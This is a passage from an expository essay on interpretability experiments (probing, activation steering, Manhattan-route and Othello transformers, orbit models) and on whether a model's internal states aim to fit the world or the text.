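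The same caution applies to the probes for places and dates. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) presents them as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics. The patterns persisted when the prompts were reworded, and the same patterns appeared for cities and landmarks. These results make coincidence unlikely, but they don't rule out an explanation in terms of text.

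### One vector for many capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used an intervention to study how a small model, GPT2-Medium, gets from a country to its capital:

1. They showed the model a question about France's capital with its answer, then asked for Poland's capital.
2. They read off the model's leading candidate for the next word after each layer. After layer 18 it was "Poland", and after layer 19 it was "Warsaw".
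3. They saved the vector that one component of layer 19 had added to the activations.
4. They inserted this vector at layers 18 to 23 while the model read nonsense, such as "table mug free China" over and over, which gave no hint that anyone wanted a capital.

With the vector in place, the model's top candidate changed from "China" to "Beijing". Across 248 countries and territories, the correct capital rose from roughly tenth place to third.

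But the method often failed. The right capital came first only 21.3 per cent of the time, and the vector had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases. The researchers suspect that the model only weakly associated rarely mentioned countries with their capitals. Sometimes the vector produced an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

Some of the failures might also come from adding a vector to all the activations at once. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that much of the information in a language model's activations has nothing to do with meaning. For example, the activation for "boat" may reflect its first letter and the words it rhymes with. On this view, arithmetic on meanings works only within a limited subspace.

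The successes are evidence that the model sometimes uses one relation for many countries. They don't show whether that relation links countries to their capitals or country names to the city names that usually follow them in sentences about capitals. For Poland and China, either relation would give the same word.

### Moving cities on the globe

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) directly changed how well a model's activations matched the world. They trained a probe to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. They then had the model complete sentences that named a city and ended "is located in the country of". Halfway through the network, they adjusted the city's activations in 80 small steps, moving the probe's reading either towards the true coordinates or away from them.

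Moving towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving away from them reduced it almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates helped so little because the model was already doing about as well as it could.

The two changes may also have differed in size. Steps that reduce a probe's squared error usually shrink as the error does, while steps that increase it tend to grow. Eighty steps that increase the error could therefore take the activations far outside their normal range, where the network might fail at many tasks.

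A companion experiment makes general damage a less likely explanation. The researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Random changes to the activations did not affect its accuracy. When the researchers moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not enough to change the classifier's answer. Damage alone would not shift the scores towards South America. But the researchers had trained this classifier to find countries, so its behaviour is weaker evidence about what the language model itself uses.

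Williams identifies two further gaps. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was true, although GPT-Neo had learned only to predict text. They also adjusted only the match with real locations. If they had adjusted a match with word statistics by the same amount, accuracy might have changed just as much.

### Adjusting two matches separately

Williams proposes an experiment that would fill both gaps. The experimenter picks a layer and rearranges its activations in two ways, one that better matches the real relation between countries and capitals and one that better matches how often country and city names occur together. The experimenter then checks which change improves the network's performance more. As a second check, the experimenter can weaken each match, and weakening the one the network relies on should harm performance more.

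The experiment needs countries for which the two structures differ. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Poland is unsuitable because Warsaw is both its capital and the city people mention most.

Williams presents this as a way to find out which correspondence a network exploits. It also comes close to measuring targets in Cummins's sense, because it tests which fit explains the network's success.

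Suppose a model trained only to predict text reads two kinds of passage about Australia's capital. In reference works the next word is "Canberra", while in passages by people who are bad at geography it is "Sydney". The numbers in the table are invented. The middle columns give the probability *p* that the model assigned to the actual next word, and the last column gives the average of −log *p* over the two kinds of passage, where lower is better.

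| Change to the layer | Reference works | Writers bad at geography | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Closer to real capitals | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Closer to word co-occurrence | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

These results would favour the real capitals as the layer's target. The column for writers who are bad at geography is the most informative, because moving the activations towards Canberra made the model better at predicting "Sydney". This would make sense if later layers started from the real capital and replaced it with a typical mistake. If they started from Sydney, they might replace it with some other city. If the layer relied on word co-occurrence, the second change should help more instead.

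### Whether the test assumes its answer

Choosing the wrong measure of success can reverse the test's result. Suppose that in another network, the later layers output whatever city the chosen layer contains. The network reads "The capital of Australia is", and in this invented case 80 per cent of writers continue with "Sydney" and the rest with "Canberra". At first the network gives each city a probability of one half.

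| Change to the layer | Probability of the true answer | Loss in predicting writers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Closer to real capitals | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| Closer to word co-occurrence | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the network's task is to give true answers, the first change helps and the second harms, but if its task is to predict text, the opposite is true. Williams therefore wants to measure success by the task the network was trained to do.

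This test can look circular, because we have to decide whether the network is supposed to fit the world or the text before we can run it. In the second example, it is circular. The layer's city goes straight to the output, so the result just repeats our choice of measure.

But the first example measured success at predicting text, and the result still favoured the real capitals. The test takes the whole network's task as given and uses it to find the target of an internal state. We can learn something new from it when later layers have to transform that state before the network answers. Experimenters should therefore include passages by writers with different beliefs, not just one bare sentence.

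The measure still has to come from another source, such as the network's training history. People may disagree about which task that training set, since human ratings could train a model to tell the truth or to please its raters. An experimenter could run the test with a measure for each task. If both results support the same structure, the dispute doesn't matter for that layer.

A harder problem is that "word co-occurrence" could mean many things. Sydney may be the city people mention most often with Australia, while Canberra is the one they mention most often in sentences containing the word "capital". A critic could keep refining the text statistic until it matched the real capitals everywhere, and then no adjustment could improve the match with one without improving the match with the other. The two could be separated only if the world changed before the text did, as in the imagined case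 of Poland moving its capital to Kraków. The refined statistic might also no longer be a fact about text alone, because if it counts only writers who know their geography, it relies on the real capitals to determine which writers to count.

### A taxi that loses its place

Researchers have compared rival structures more closely in small artificial worlds, where they know all the facts. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the models had to predict the next direction. Nearly all their predictions were legal turns.

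The researchers then tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes that the models produced. Even the map from their best model, which had trained on random walks through the city, contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have needed flyovers. They also tested pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both, but this model failed in about half the cases. It also did much worse when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true street map.

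A driver with a bad map and a driver who has lost her place on a good map can take the same wrong turn, so the routes alone can't show which kind of error the model made. To find out, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations. They computed a direction in activation space for each intersection by subtracting the overall average activation from the average at that intersection. With these directions, they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections at least nine times out of ten.

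The experimenters tested whether the model used the directions by changing the taxi's location in its activations. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the second's. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the second intersection. It chose that move in only 8 per cent of cases when they added a random intersection's direction, and never when they left the activations unchanged.

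The model still made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of rides in a harder test. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of these mistakes to interference. The model has directions for more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so many of them overlap. When the signal for the taxi's real position was weak, another intersection's signal could take over. The researchers then strengthened the correct signal after every move:

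| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed despite forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Score for allowing the same continuations | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The last test covered 146 pairs of routes. The activations correctly identified the shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The failures came from difficult continuations, not from errors about where the two routes had met.

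The random-walk model therefore seems to have an accurate map of Manhattan's streets. Its typical error is to apply the state for one intersection when the taxi is at another. In Cummins's terms, the content is the wrong intersection and the target is the taxi's current position. The error is unforced, because the model has a state for the right intersection and often does better when an experimenter strengthens that state.

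Another experiment counts against the proposal that the state is only supposed to fit the set of moves available now. The proposal has some support, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions in the model, and it implies that confusing two such intersections is no error. But Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a move and checked which direction grew most afterwards. For 76.6 per cent of streets, it was the direction for the correct next intersection. A state that represented only the current options couldn't produce this result, because the same move from two intersections with the same options leads to different places.

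In a model trained on shortest routes, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections from the activations. They did find a state that tracked the direction of the destination, and changing that state steered the taxi. The model probably represents where its destination lies but has no good map of the streets in between. If so, many of its wrong turns after a detour are forced errors, because it has no state that represents the intersection it has reached.

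Difficult tests can also make an accurate map look inaccurate. In the harder test, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a version of the benchmark that avoids routes longer than those the model has learned to plan, so that contradictions are more likely to come from the map. Next-latent prediction also trains a model to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two models of the same size. They recovered 94.8 per cent of the tested street connections from the model trained this way and 81.9 per cent from the other.

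None of this shows whether the model's target is Manhattan or the text, because the researchers generated the routes from a street map, and the rules of the routes match that map exactly. If the city closed a street, the model would still include it in routes. The model's training history suggests that its target is the map behind the routes, in which case this would not be a mistake.

### Boards and legal moves

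Models trained on the board game Othello raise a similar question about targets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models that had learned to predict moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. In other tests, where models were given small new tasks that depended on the board, they tended to treat different boards that allowed the same next moves alike.

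We could say that these models represent the board inaccurately, or that they represent the legal moves accurately. The original training objective fits both descriptions. A model needs only the current legal moves to predict the next move, but the legal moves later in the game depend on the rest of the board.

This experiment compares two candidate structures, as Williams recommends, but it does so by training the models further. It shows which differences between boards the models readily use in a new task. To find out which structure supported their original predictions, an experimenter would have to vary how closely the models match each structure and see which change affected those predictions more.

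### Forces and ellipses

The same researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its answers. The true law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't even mention distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to the correct law every time.

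The transformer's answers about force were wrong, but that doesn't show it had been misrepresenting forces while it predicted positions. Kepler predicted planetary motion from the shapes of orbits, without Newton's law of gravitation. A network that did the same could have accurate states whose target was the shape of the orbit, and no states whose target was force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested this idea with new, simplified models. Some could see the last 100 positions of a planet, which is enough to fit an ellipse. Others could see only the last two, which is enough to work out the next position from the force. The researchers trained linear probes for both kinds of quantity and scored them with *R*², on which 1 is a perfect fit:

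| Positions the model could see | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The models with the longer view also predicted distant positions better, which is some reason to think that fitting an ellipse helped them. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, which could read both quantities fairly easily from both kinds of model. An experiment could instead change the encoded ellipse in one run and the encoded force in another, by comparable amounts, and measure how much each change affected the next predicted position. If changing the ellipse did more harm in the model with the longer view, that would be better evidence that its states were supposed to fit the ellipse.

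The original orbit model may not have fitted ellipses either. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the order of the bins only roughly, with an *R*² of about 0.86, and that a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. They argue that a model without accurate positions can't work out distances, and so can't work out forces. They acknowledge that the positions might be stored in a form that a linear probe misses, which would help explain how the model predicted orbits so well.
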